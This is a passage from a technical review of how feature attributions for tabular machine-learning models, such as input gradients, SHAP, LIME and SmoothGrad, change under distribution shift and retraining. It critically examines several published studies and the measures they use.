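Top-k overlap is partly due to chance. If two rankings of d columns are random, each feature in the first top-k set has a probability of k/d of being in the second. Random top-5 sets therefore share, on average, 83% of their members when a table has 6 columns and 22% when it has 23. Meyer and colleagues used tables of these sizes, the Adult income data and the HELOC credit data, and they note that high scores are easier to reach with few features.

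One correction is to subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible improvement over it: (overlap − k/d)/(1 − k/d). Overlaps of 0.90 on the 6-column table and 0.53 on the 23-column table both become 0.40. If the signs are also random, the chance level for sign agreement is half that for feature agreement, or 42% and 11% in these tables.

Setting k to a fixed share of the columns keeps the chance level of feature agreement constant, but not that of rank agreement. Two random rankings of d columns have the same feature at a given position with probability 1/d, whatever k is. Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on a table of criminal defendants with 7 columns and a table of German loan applicants with 20, using the same shares of columns. Rank agreement was lower on the larger table, and they suggest that one reason is the larger number of possible rankings. Chance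 alone would give rank agreement of 14% on the first table and 5% on the second.

Random rankings are a weak baseline, though, because two models trained on the same data should agree more than random rankings do. To find the effect of a shift, an analyst can retrain the model several times on the original data with different random seeds and check whether agreement across the shift is lower than agreement between those models.

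### Environments without matching rows

In a retrained-model comparison, both models can receive the same row, so every measure above applies row by row. In a fixed-model comparison, the gradient at a given row cannot change, so the analyst has to compare different rows. However, the data do not pair applicants in one region with applicants in another.

When the attributions are computed on the same rows, it is better to measure agreement at each row and then average the scores. Comparing the average gradients of the two environments is the simplest method, but it loses information about individual rows. Suppose one model has slopes of 1 and −1 at two rows, and another has slopes of −1 and 1 at the same rows. Both average slopes are 0, so the distance between them is 0, although the slopes differ by 2 at each row.

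Another option is to match similar rows. To measure the size of a dataset shift, Meyer and colleagues use a Hungarian matching, which pairs the rows of two equally large datasets one-to-one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. An analyst could compare gradients within the same pairs. But with a fixed model, closer matches reveal less, because partners with identical features have identical gradients. For the earlier model x₁² + 2x₂, partners whose x₁ values differ by 0.1 have slopes in x₁ that differ by 0.2. If x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in one region and between 2 and 3 in the other, the slopes differ by 4 on average under any pairing. Matching removes the effect of a different mix of rows where the environments overlap, but not the effect of moving to rows unlike any in the other environment.

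With a common reference, the analyst doesn't need pairs. The reference could be a list of expected signs to compare with the attributions in each environment. It could also be a second model trained in the new environment, since both models can receive the same new rows. In the hospital example where the marker's relation to the disease reverses, the kept model's gradient is (0.5, 0.5) and the refitted model's is (0.5, −0.5), so their cosine is 0. Li and colleagues use their own measure, the scientific consistency score, and their training method creates comparable inputs by mixing samples from different environments.

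### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

An explainer that returned +1 for income and −1 for debt for every applicant and every loan model would produce attributions that agree perfectly between environments and after retraining. Loan officers might find these attributions plausible, but they would be unfaithful to a model that ignores debt.

An analyst can measure agreement from the two attributions alone, but testing faithfulness requires the model, so that the analyst can change a row and compare the actual effect with the one the gradient predicts. Krishna and colleagues discuss two other tests of faithfulness and their limits. One compares an attribution with the true importance of each feature, which is seldom known outside synthetic data. The other removes the top features and retrains the model, which outsiders usually cannot do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with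 Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

Measuring plausibility requires people or their recorded knowledge. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), language researchers usually test plausibility by asking people directly or by measuring the overlap with passages that people have marked. For tabular data, an analyst could ask experts what sign they expect for each column before they see the model's attributions, then report how many signs match. Baehrens and colleagues did something similar when they compared their ranking of molecular substructures with known chemistry.

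A good result on one test does not imply a good result on another. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. Low agreement between two models' attributions is also hard to interpret on its own. If both attributions are faithful, it shows that the models behave differently, but otherwise the attribution method may have caused it.

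### Attributions as random quantities

The measures so far treat an attribution as a fixed vector, but methods that rely on random sampling can give a different vector each time they are run on the same model and row. On a breast-cancer table, Müller and colleagues found an average distance of about 83,000 between repeated KernelSHAP runs with 25 samples, the default in their software. The average distance was 0.45 with 50 samples. A comparison between environments at the default setting would have measured mostly sampling noise.

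In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, published in August, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) study this kind of variation by running an explainer 50 times on the same row and estimating the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two features' distributions is 1 minus the ratio of their shared area to the total area they cover, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is "k-stable" up to the largest k for which the top k features are separated by at least a chosen distance, usually 0.9.

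If both scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the distance is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For means 0.10 apart and a standard deviation of 0.05, the distance is 0.81, which is too low. It reaches 0.9 when the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

The tests covered four tabular datasets, four types of model and four methods: LIME, SHAP, a random baseline and DiCE, which looks for changes to a row that would alter its prediction. For random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on 74% to 100% of rows, depending on the dataset. The tests did not include input gradients. The measure would provide very little information about a plain gradient, because repeating the calculation for a fixed model and row always gives the same answer, so the ranking is perfectly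 stable unless there are ties. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise, would be a more useful test case.

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can also achieve the highest score. They also acknowledge that this distance can be large between two features with equal average scores if one score varies much more than the other, even though neither feature is more important.

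In Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *RoSHAP*, published in May, the variation comes from refitting the model. Each round draws a new training sample from the data with replacement, fits a model and computes SHAP values on the rows left out. Summing a feature's absolute SHAP values over the rows gives its total for that round. The RoSHAP score is

(1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of rounds in which the total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of the totals. Suppose one feature has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and is never zero. Its score is 50. A second feature with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 6 and a zero total in 10% of rounds scores only 21.6.

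They simulated a table of 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which 10 carried a signal, and fitted boosted trees. RoSHAP placed 8 of the 10 among its top 12 features, with either 1,000 rounds or 10. A single SHAP run placed 4 there and gave the strongest signal a score of zero. On real data, they compared RoSHAP with ordinary SHAP, LIME, information gain and the importance scores built into the models. In a test on molecules described by 166 features, the choice of method made little difference to the accuracy of models refitted on the selected features. They did not compare it with input gradients. ("IG" in their results stands for information gain, not Integrated Gradients.)

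The justification for using few rounds is a theorem that the totals are approximately normal. The theorem assumes that a feature's SHAP values at different rows are independent, which is doubtful because one refitted model produces all the values in a round. In the simulation, one signal feature had a total of exactly zero in 37% of rounds. This would be very unlikely if the values were independent across rows, but it happens easily when the model drops a feature.

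RoSHAP's absolute values are a more serious problem for comparisons between environments, because they hide changes of sign, as the squares in VARSHAP do. Refitting on resampled rows also measures only variation within one dataset. An analyst could still apply the resampling to signed gradients in each environment and check whether the difference between environments is large compared with the variation within them.

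## A fixed model in a new environment

The most direct test of input gradients in a new environment uses data on the growth of cities. Li and colleagues trained a model on eight of nine world regions, kept it fixed and examined its input gradients in the ninth, repeating this with each region left out in turn. On average, the gradients agreed moderately with expert knowledge in-distribution and not at all in the left-out region. How far this result applies to tabular models depends on the data, the score and the rows used to compute each number.

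### The Urban Land test

The Urban Land dataset divides the world's land into 997,022 grid cells, each about 14 kilometres wide at the equator. *Deep Learning for Spatiotemporal Modeling of Urbanization* (Li, Gao and Peng, 2021) describes the nine columns of the same grid: distance to the nearest water, distance to the nearest city, mean elevation, range of slope, land area, population in 2000, and the share of urban land in 1980, 1990 and 2000. In that paper, the outcome is the change in a cell's urban share between 2000 and 2010.

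In the 2023 test, Li and colleagues laid the columns out as a map with nine layers, cut it into patches of 16 × 16 cells and used ERM to train a U-Net, a convolutional network that makes a prediction for every cell from the cell and its surroundings. The gradient of one prediction has 9 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 entries, because a cell's growth may depend on its neighbours' population as well as its own. To get one number per column, an analyst has to combine 256 entries, and entries of opposite sign can cancel. Because the network processes the table as an image, the test is weaker evidence about models that score each row separately.

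Li and colleagues judged the gradients by their scientific consistency, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients and the feature importances from models that domain experts have verified. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Scientific consistency therefore measures plausibility. A low score does not make the gradient unfaithful, since it is still the exact derivative of the network. Li and colleagues measured fidelity to the model in a parallel experiment on animal photographs, using an image explanation method called Grad-CAM. Average fidelity for ERM fell from 0.778 to 0.584 at new camera locations. This drop does not confirm the one on Urban Land, because the two concern different properties.

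### Results by region

The regional scores from Li and colleagues are below, with the largest falls first.

| Left-out region | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | 0.545 | −0.707 | 1.252 |
| South America | 0.341 | −0.837 | 1.178 |
| Russia | 0.257 | −0.856 | 1.113 |
| South Asia | 0.520 | −0.504 | 1.024 |
| North America | 0.236 | −0.653 | 0.889 |
| Africa | 0.968 | 0.810 | 0.158 |
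| Oceania | 0.944 | 0.855 | 0.089 |
| Europe | 0.169 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| East Asia | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.056 |
| Average | 0.535 | −0.113 | 0.648 |

Li and colleagues also express the average fall as 32.4%, which is 0.648 divided by 2, the width of the score's range. The fall is 121% of the in-distribution average.

Neither percentage describes a typical region. Agreement with the experts' importances fell by less than 0.16 in Africa, East Asia, Europe and Oceania, and by 0.89 to 1.25 in the other five regions, where it ended below zero. Europe's attributions hardly matched the experts' importances to begin with, so its small fall is not a good result.

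Random gradients would be unlikely to produce these scores. The cosine between two random directions in nine dimensions exceeds 0.65 in magnitude only about 4% of the time, yet seven of the nine out-of-distribution scores do. Reversing the sign of every gradient entry for Russia would change its score from −0.856 to 0.856, as high as the score for Oceania.

One possible cause is that the gradient of a dominant column changes sign. For example, against an invented reference of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), the gradient (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) scores almost 1, but (−0.5, 0.2, 0.2) scores −0.58. The published scores cannot show whether this happened because they combine all nine columns, but average gradients for each column and region would show it.

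### Which rows the in-distribution scores describe

The table labels its two score columns only "ID" and "OOD". The nine models' in-distribution scores range from 0.169 to 0.968. This spread would be surprising if the test used held-out patches from each model's eight training regions, as is usual, because any two models share seven of those regions. In the photograph experiment, where any two models share only two of three training locations, the four ERM scores lie between 0.761 and 0.806, though on a different measure.

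The network's gradients may vary greatly between training runs, even on nearly the same data. Part of the difference between regions would then be due to chance. Several runs per region would show how large that part is, but the table gives only one value for each region.

Alternatively, the in-distribution score for Africa may come from African patches and a model whose training set included African data. This would explain the wide range, because the regions differ. But it would compare two models in one region instead of one model in two environments, which is closer to a retrained-model comparison. Li and colleagues' published code reproduces only their image experiments, so it does not show which interpretation is correct.

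Overlap between patches adds to the uncertainty. Li, Gao and Peng cut a patch around every land cell and assigned it to a region by its central cell. With 16 × 16 patches, those centred on adjacent cells in the same row share 94% of their cells. If the later test sampled patches this way and split them at random, its in-distribution test patches would be near-copies of training patches. Patches near a border would also contain cells from both regions, so the model would have seen parts of the left-out region during training, which could make the measured fall too small.

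### Whether one reference fits every region

A low score may also reflect a poor reference. The scores listed for Europe and North America were already low in-distribution, at 0.169 and 0.236. If European cities grow for different reasons than African cities but share the same reference importances, a model that correctly learned the European pattern would score badly in Europe.

A study of gene silencing by Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, shows how far a relation can change between settings. Two days into the experiment, the rank correlation between the abundance of an RNA transcript and an indirect measure of silencing was −0.28 in one human cell line and −0.47 in another. In the second line it was about zero by day 7. Importances based on day 2 would be a poor reference for day 7. (The example is not a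 clean one, because the outcome is itself the change from day 2 to day 7, which partly builds in a negative correlation with abundance on day 2. These are also correlations in the data, not attributions.)

The signs of the reference also matter, because many importance measures are never negative but gradients can be. For example, urban growth probably declines with distance from the nearest city, so a correct gradient for that column would be negative. If the reference contained only magnitudes, this correct gradient would lower the score.

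The data also leave some gradient entries poorly determined. A cell's urban shares in 1980, 1990 and 2000 are bound to be closely related, so a model can divide its weight among them in many ways, as with the two income columns earlier. Suppose that the reference gives them 0.3 each and the model's gradients are 1.3, −0.2 and −0.2. Both sets add up to 0.9, so the model responds exactly as the reference implies when all three shares rise by the same amount, but the cosine similarity over these columns is only 0.39. In a new region where the three shares are related differently, the division of weight would affect predictions too.

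Training a second, local model in each left-out region would help separate these explanations. If the local model's gradients matched the reference and the fixed model's did not, the fixed model would have missed a relation that holds in that region. If neither matched, the reference would be the more likely problem. Regional prediction errors would also help distinguish a model that predicts well despite a negative score from one that has failed altogether.

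The test shows that the gradients of one kind of network can move far from an expert reference in some regions, which led Li and colleagues to develop their training method, DRE. The test does not establish how often this happens or whether the model or the reference is wrong.

### Using attributions to detect a shift

No comparable fixed-model test of input gradients on ordinary tables appears to have been published as of October 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies of other attribution methods, mostly on tree models, whose plain gradients are zero.

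*Explanation Shift* uses changes in SHAP values to detect when a model is working in unfamiliar conditions. The analyst trains a model and computes SHAP values for held-out rows from the original environment and for rows from the new one. The analyst then fits a logistic regression to predict each row's environment from its SHAP values. If the regression does no better than chance, the model is treating the two sets of rows alike. If it does better, its coefficients indicate which features are responsible for the difference. The method does not need outcomes from the new environment.

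In one simulation, the outcome was x₁x₂ plus noise, and the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same, so separate tests on the two columns found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). But the distributions of a boosted-tree model's SHAP values differed clearly, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

Input gradients would not necessarily reveal the same shift. The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so if the model were exactly this function, the distribution of each gradient entry would also stay the same. An analyst would have to look at the entries jointly, for instance through the average gradient outer product, whose off-diagonal entry would rise from 0 to 0.2.

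Another simulation used the model x₁ + x₂. Initially x₁ lay between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The simulation then swapped the two ranges. The distribution of predictions stayed the same, but the SHAP values changed because they depend on each feature's distance from its original mean. The gradient was (1, 1) throughout, which correctly describes the model but does not show that the inputs changed.

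The researchers trained boosted trees on Californian census records from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied the model to records from 2018. The 2018 SHAP values from California were the hardest to tell apart from the originals, and those from Puerto Rico were the easiest, with citizenship status as the most important feature. Their version of SHAP takes its background from the training rows stored in the trees, so the new rows alone caused these differences.

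The detector cannot find a pure concept shift because it uses no outcomes from the new environment, as its developers acknowledge. An earlier version of *Explanation Shift* includes an example in which SHAP values change under concept shift, but this is a retrained-model comparison. It trains a second model on the new outcomes, which an analyst monitoring a model often lacks.

### Stable attributions and falling accuracy

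Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, take a less favourable view of attributions as a warning signal. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five tables, changed the features of the test rows and compared SHAP rankings before and after. In one set of tests they added Gaussian noise. In another they added what they call uniform noise, multiplying each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifting it up or down.

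With Gaussian noise, the five highest-ranked features and their order stayed the same in seven of ten tests. With uniform noise, they stayed the same in only one of ten. (Three of the reported top-five results are arithmetically impossible, and one of them affects the first count. For boosted trees on crime data with Gaussian noise, the paper reports the same five features but only four in their original positions, although the fifth would then have to be in its original position too. If the order did not change in that test, the count is eight of ten.)

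The stable rankings were less misleading than Zafar and colleagues suggest. In six of the seven cases reported as stable with Gaussian noise, the model's performance hardly changed either. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by 1.3 points or less. In the seventh, a random forest on synthetic data, the AUC fell from 94.7 to 84.6 while the top five features stayed the same. The one stable case with uniform noise was boosted trees on consumer spending data, where the AUC fell from 85.4 to 79.5.

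The added noise changes both P(X) and P(Y | X), although Zafar and colleagues describe it as covariate drift. If a person earns $50,000 and noise changes the recorded income to $60,000, the person's outcome still depends on the true income. Recorded income therefore becomes a poorer predictor of the outcome, but a fixed model's attributions cannot reflect this.

Another test in the same study used no artificial noise. Models trained on consumer spending from 2017 to 2019 were slightly less accurate in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest kept the same top five features in the same order. The boosted trees kept four of their top five, and only two of those stayed in the same position. So whether attributions appear stable under a real shift can depend as much on the model as on the shift.

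The most serious failure was on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants. Strong noise in age and race raised the random forest's false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was outside SHAP's top five features both before and after the noise was added, so the ranking did not reveal its role. Zafar and colleagues rightly conclude that stable attributions are not evidence of fairness. The same is true of input gradients, because neither method uses the outcomes needed to count false positives.

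As an alternative, Zafar and colleagues fit a single decision tree to imitate the model's predictions, then refit it on the changed data. The tree's top features changed in most tests. However, a refitted tree can change just because the sample is different. The full monitoring system also raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including one where the AUC did not fall. They acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms.

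The two papers seem to conflict partly because they summarise attributions differently. If every SHAP value doubled, the order of the features would stay the same, but a classifier trained on the values could separate the old rows from the new. Someone using gradients to monitor a model should likewise compare the full distribution of signed gradients instead of a list of top features. A change in that distribution shows only that the rows differ in a way that affects the model's response, not that the predictions have become worse.

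### Fidelity over time in fraud data

A ranking could also stay stable while becoming less faithful to the model. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested this on card transactions with an isolation forest, which looks for unusual rows without using fraud labels. The forest splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to rows that it can separate from the rest in few splits. The attribution method, ExIFFI, credits the column used at each split along a row's path, and gives more credit when fewer training rows take the same branch. For example, if 1,000 training rows reach a split, the column receives a credit of 100 when 10 of them follow the row's branch, and 2 when 500 do.

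Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of transactions and divided the rest into four periods of 59,054 transactions each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in each later period. Two tests found no significant concept shift, although that doesn't prove there was none.

The ranking of features changed modestly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between adjacent periods. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced each row's top five features with their training medians and recorded how much the anomaly score changed. The average change was 3.49% of the score in the first period and 3.17% in the fourth, a relative decline of 9.1%. Replacing random features had a far smaller effect in every period, so the attributions still identified features that the model used.

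Ozechi interprets the decline as a loss of fidelity caused by drift, but his other results are evidence against this. A forest trained only on the fourth period also showed a decline, from 3.06% in the first period to 2.89% in the fourth. If distance from the training data caused the loss, this forest should have done best in the fourth period. More likely, the later transactions differ in a way that makes the scores of all these forests less sensitive to the replacement. For example, the top features may lie closer to their medians, so replacing them changes the scores less even if the attributions are just as good. A better test would compare the top five features with the five most influential features in each period.

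Ozechi also checked whether the original forest's attributions still described newer forests, each trained on all the data up to the end of a later period. Replacing the features that the original forest ranked highest changed a newer forest's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the newer forest's own top features. This gap did not widen over time. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on the same transactions would also differ somewhat. Without a comparison of two such forests, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the new data and how much from retraining.

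## Retraining the model on shifted data

Two neural networks trained on the same data usually have different input gradients, because they start from different random weights. The size of this variation is the baseline for judging any change in the gradients after retraining on shifted data.

### Variation without a shift

Black and colleagues measured this variation on two image datasets and five tabular datasets: German borrowers, Taiwanese borrowers, the Adult income data, patients taking warfarin, and brain recordings of people with and without seizures. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights, and 500 more whose training data differed by a single row. They drew 24 networks from each group and compared the plain gradients of every pair on the same test rows. As a baseline, they compared one network's gradients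 at different rows. The table shows the average share of the top five features that two gradients had in common, with the baseline taken from the seed experiment.

| Data | Different rows, same network | Same row, different seeds | Same row, one training row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
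| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

On German Credit, networks trained with different seeds shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features. Networks whose training data differed by one row shared about 2.5, so the often-quoted figure of "fewer than two" applies only to a change of seed.

The seizure networks are more surprising. They were about 97.5% accurate, and all 24 networks, trained with different seeds, gave the same label to 94% of the test rows. Yet the top features of two networks at the same row overlapped slightly less than those of one network at two different rows. These ordinary networks came fairly close to the artificial construction used to prove that identical labels can go with unrelated gradients.

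Columns that vary together probably explain part of the disagreement. German Credit has 20 attributes, which become 61 columns when each category gets its own column, and the seizure table has 178 readings from a continuous recording. As in the example of the two income columns, such data leave some directions of the gradient poorly determined, so the gradient in those directions still depends on the initial weights. Networks whose training data differ by one row start from the same weights, which would help explain why they agree more.

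Attributions for tree models also vary between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports tests of 20 boosted-tree models per dataset that differed only in their seeds. The ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value was unstable on 68% of the tabular datasets, using a 10% threshold for how often two features swapped order. The paper presents this figure only as an estimate for typical benchmark tables. According to its title, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. The two income columns show why this is plausible. If one model relies slightly more on the first column and another on the second, a faithful ranking of all the features must change between the models.

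Small samples add to the problem, even for linear models. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports on 100 random train-test splits of each of several tables of student data. On the smallest table, with 145 rows, the standard deviation of a feature's random-forest importance was 18% to 41% of its mean. In cancer data with far more genes than patients, Xiang and colleagues found different top-three genes in three runs that all classified the test patients perfectly.

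### Averaging over several networks

A lender can reduce this variation by averaging several networks. Suppose each network's gradient is a common part plus independent variation, and the correlation between two networks' gradients is r. The expected correlation between two averages of n networks is then about nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). For German Credit, where r was 0.28 across seeds, this gives 0.66 for averages of 5 networks and 0.85 for averages of 15.

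These predictions come from a simple formula, but the experiments are consistent with them. Black and colleagues found that averaging doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures, on average across the datasets. They describe the increase as linear in the number of networks up to 20, the most they tried, though it cannot stay linear because a correlation is at most 1.

Their own method, the selective ensemble, takes a majority vote and abstains when a two-sided test, normally at the 5% level, does not reject the hypothesis that the two leading classes are equally likely. At that level, an ensemble of 5 networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. An ensemble of 10 needs at least 9 votes for one class in a two-class problem. With 20 networks trained from different seeds, the method abstained on 16.5% of German Credit rows and on 1.4% to 3.1%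 of rows in the other four tables.

Whenever two selective ensembles both made a prediction on a test row, they gave it the same label. Abstaining also raised the agreement between attributions on German Credit. Part of this gain may come from leaving out difficult rows, and the applicants in those rows still need a decision and an explanation.

The averaged gradient is faithful if the lender uses the average of the networks' scores. It is less suitable for a majority vote, which returns a label and has no useful derivative. It would also be a poor explanation of a decision that a single network made.

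Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for ways to build an ensemble with less. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five tabular financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. One of their methods adds random noise to the weights of each trained network and averages the resulting variants. Another connects two trained networks by a curve through weight space along which the loss stays almost constant, and samples networks from that curve. Combining the two methods gave up to a fivefold improvement over an ordinary ensemble with the same number of trained networks.

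Ensembling does not prevent changes caused by the data. If income becomes a better predictor of repayment, all the networks in the new ensemble will tend to give it more weight. But the ensemble reduces random variation, which makes such a change easier to detect.

### From a change in the data to a change in the gradient

Meyer and colleagues study retraining after the data have changed. They first bound how far the model's weights can move, then how much the gradient can change as a result. Their theory covers fine-tuning, in which training on the new data starts from the old model's weights.

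Let θ₁ be the weights fitted to the old data and θ₂ the weights fitted to the new data. Training minimises the average loss plus γ‖θ‖², where γ is the weight-decay strength. A Hungarian matching pairs old rows with new ones, and d is the average distance between paired rows. The Lipschitz constant K is the greatest rate at which the old model's loss can change as a row changes. Replacing the old rows with the new ones can therefore raise the old model's average loss by at most Kd.

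The weight decay term then limits how far the weights can move. It curves the loss upwards in every direction, so weights at a distance r from the new minimum have a loss at least γr² above it. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the lowest losses on the old and new data, including the weight decay term, then

γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² ≤ Kd + ℓ₁ − ℓ₂.

Dividing by γ and taking square roots gives the published bound,

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(Kd/γ) + C, where C = √((ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/γ).

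Making γ ten times as large divides the first term by about 3.2 if K and d stay the same. Meyer and colleagues expect C to be very small because the two lowest losses should be similar, but a small γ magnifies any difference between them. With γ = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 gives C = 3.2, which is twice the change in weights that they measured after fine-tuning with that γ.

The other step multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient's sensitivity to them:

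average ‖∇f(x; θ₂) − ∇f(x; θ₁)‖ ≤ Λ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖.

Here Λ is the average sensitivity over the rows and over the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. For a network with one hidden layer, Λ is bounded by the average of ‖θ‖ + βφ(θ) along that line, where β limits the curvature of the activation function and φ(θ) is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along each path from an input to the output. Weight decay therefore helps both by keeping θ₁ and θ₂ close together and by making the weights smaller.

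The small network described earlier shows why curvature matters. Its hidden unit max(0, u − v) contributes 2 to the gradient for income u when it is active and 0 when it is not. At u = 0.51 and v = 0.50, the unit is barely active. If retraining changes the weight on v from −1 to −1.05, the unit switches off and the gradient for income drops from 2 to 0. The softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, replaces the kink with a smooth bend. With β = 5, the same weight change moves the gradient only from 1.02 to 0.96.

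The theory rests on strong assumptions:

- The training loss includes weight decay.
- The loss is locally quadratic around the new minimum.
- Training finds a unique minimum for each dataset.
- For the bound on Λ, the network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and its inputs are independent and normally distributed.

Real networks have many minima. For example, swapping two hidden units can move the weights far without changing the function or its gradient. The bound also becomes infinite for γ = 0 and for the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), which is the limit of softplus as β goes to infinity. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they use the bounds only to predict which training choices should help.

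The paper's definition of d compares only the features, but it should also compare the outcomes, as the proof requires, because otherwise a pure concept shift would have a distance of zero. The proof of the bound on Λ also seems to omit a sum over the columns, so the bound's curvature term should probably grow with the square root of the number of columns. Correcting this would not affect comparisons between models of the same table.

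### How far the gradients moved

The experiments use three tabular datasets with binary outcomes. The WHO dataset has 2,928 rows and 18 columns of health and economic measures, and the outcome is whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. The HELOC credit dataset has 9,871 rows and 23 columns, and a version of the Adult dataset has 32,561 rows and 6 columns. The networks have five layers of 50 units.

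For HELOC and Adult, Meyer and colleagues simulated a shift by adding Gaussian noise to all the training rows. For WHO, they trained the original model on data from before 2012 and the new model on the full table. The full table includes all the old rows, so this shift is milder than replacing the old data completely.

Some models were fine-tuned, and others were retrained from scratch. The table shows the average distances between the old and new models' weights and between their gradients on the WHO data. The softplus networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.001.

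| Network | Weights, fine-tuned | Gradients, fine-tuned | Weights, retrained | Gradients, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.37 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.23 | 0.070 | 1.97 | 0.076 |

Every change in the predicted direction reduced both distances. The results on HELOC and Adult were broadly similar, though lower curvature helped fine-tuned networks only slightly on Adult. More noise also changed the gradients more.

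Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the gradient change after retraining by 98%, from 0.150 to 0.003, while the change in the weights only halved. As noted earlier, shrinkage may account for part of this reduction. In a linear regression on one standardised feature, a weight decay of γ turns a true slope of b into a fitted slope of b/(1 + γ). If the true slope falls from 1 to 0.8, the fitted slope falls by 0.2 without weight decay and by 0.1 with γ = 1, but it loses a fifth of its value in both cases.

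### Whether the same features stayed on top

Scores based on rankings and signs do not depend on the gradients' length. Meyer and colleagues report such scores for the retrained WHO networks in an appendix. The scores appear to use the top three features, since the values for plain gradients match the top-three scores elsewhere in the paper.

| Network | Sign agreement | Consistent direction | Signed-set agreement |
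|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

All three scores improve at a weight decay of 0.01, but much less than the distances suggest. At that setting, 70% of the test rows still have a different set of top three features or a different sign for at least one of them.

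The choice of score also changes which remedy looks better. Strong weight decay is about 25 times as good as softplus with β = 5 when judged by distance, but softplus is better on all three scores based on rankings and signs. Those three scores should matter more to an applicant who wants to know which features to work on.

The main comparison between attribution methods uses ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001. For HELOC and Adult, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each cell gives the scores for the top five features after retraining, in the order sign agreement, consistent direction and signed-set agreement.

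| Method | WHO | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61; 0.61; 0.03 | 0.55; 0.71; 0.01 | 0.85; 0.57; 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94; 0.92; 0.90 | 0.94; 0.94; 0.90 | 0.98; 0.96; 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.59; 0.08; 0.06 | 0.66; 0.16; 0.07 | 0.97; 0.84; 0.84 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.61; 0.41; 0.05 | 0.70; 0.79; 0.09 | 0.84; 0.47; 0.32 |

On HELOC, only 1% of rows kept the same five top features with the same signs, but in 71% of rows every feature in either model's top five had the same sign in both. For most applicants, then, if raising a feature helped before, it would still help, although it might no longer be among the five most effective changes.

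After the chance correction described earlier, sign agreement is 0.74 for Adult, 0.55 for WHO and 0.50 for HELOC. Adult remains the most stable of the three, and its small number of columns explains only part of the difference.

LIME and KernelSHAP were less stable than SmoothGrad in nearly every comparison, but their scores also include the sampling noise discussed earlier. Meyer and colleagues mostly blame LIME's instability on the number of samples. They also evaluated these two methods on only 100 test rows. A fairer comparison would first run each method twice on the unchanged model.

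### Why SmoothGrad is so stable

SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model. The ensembles of Ley and colleagues instead smooth the model's predictions along with its explanation.

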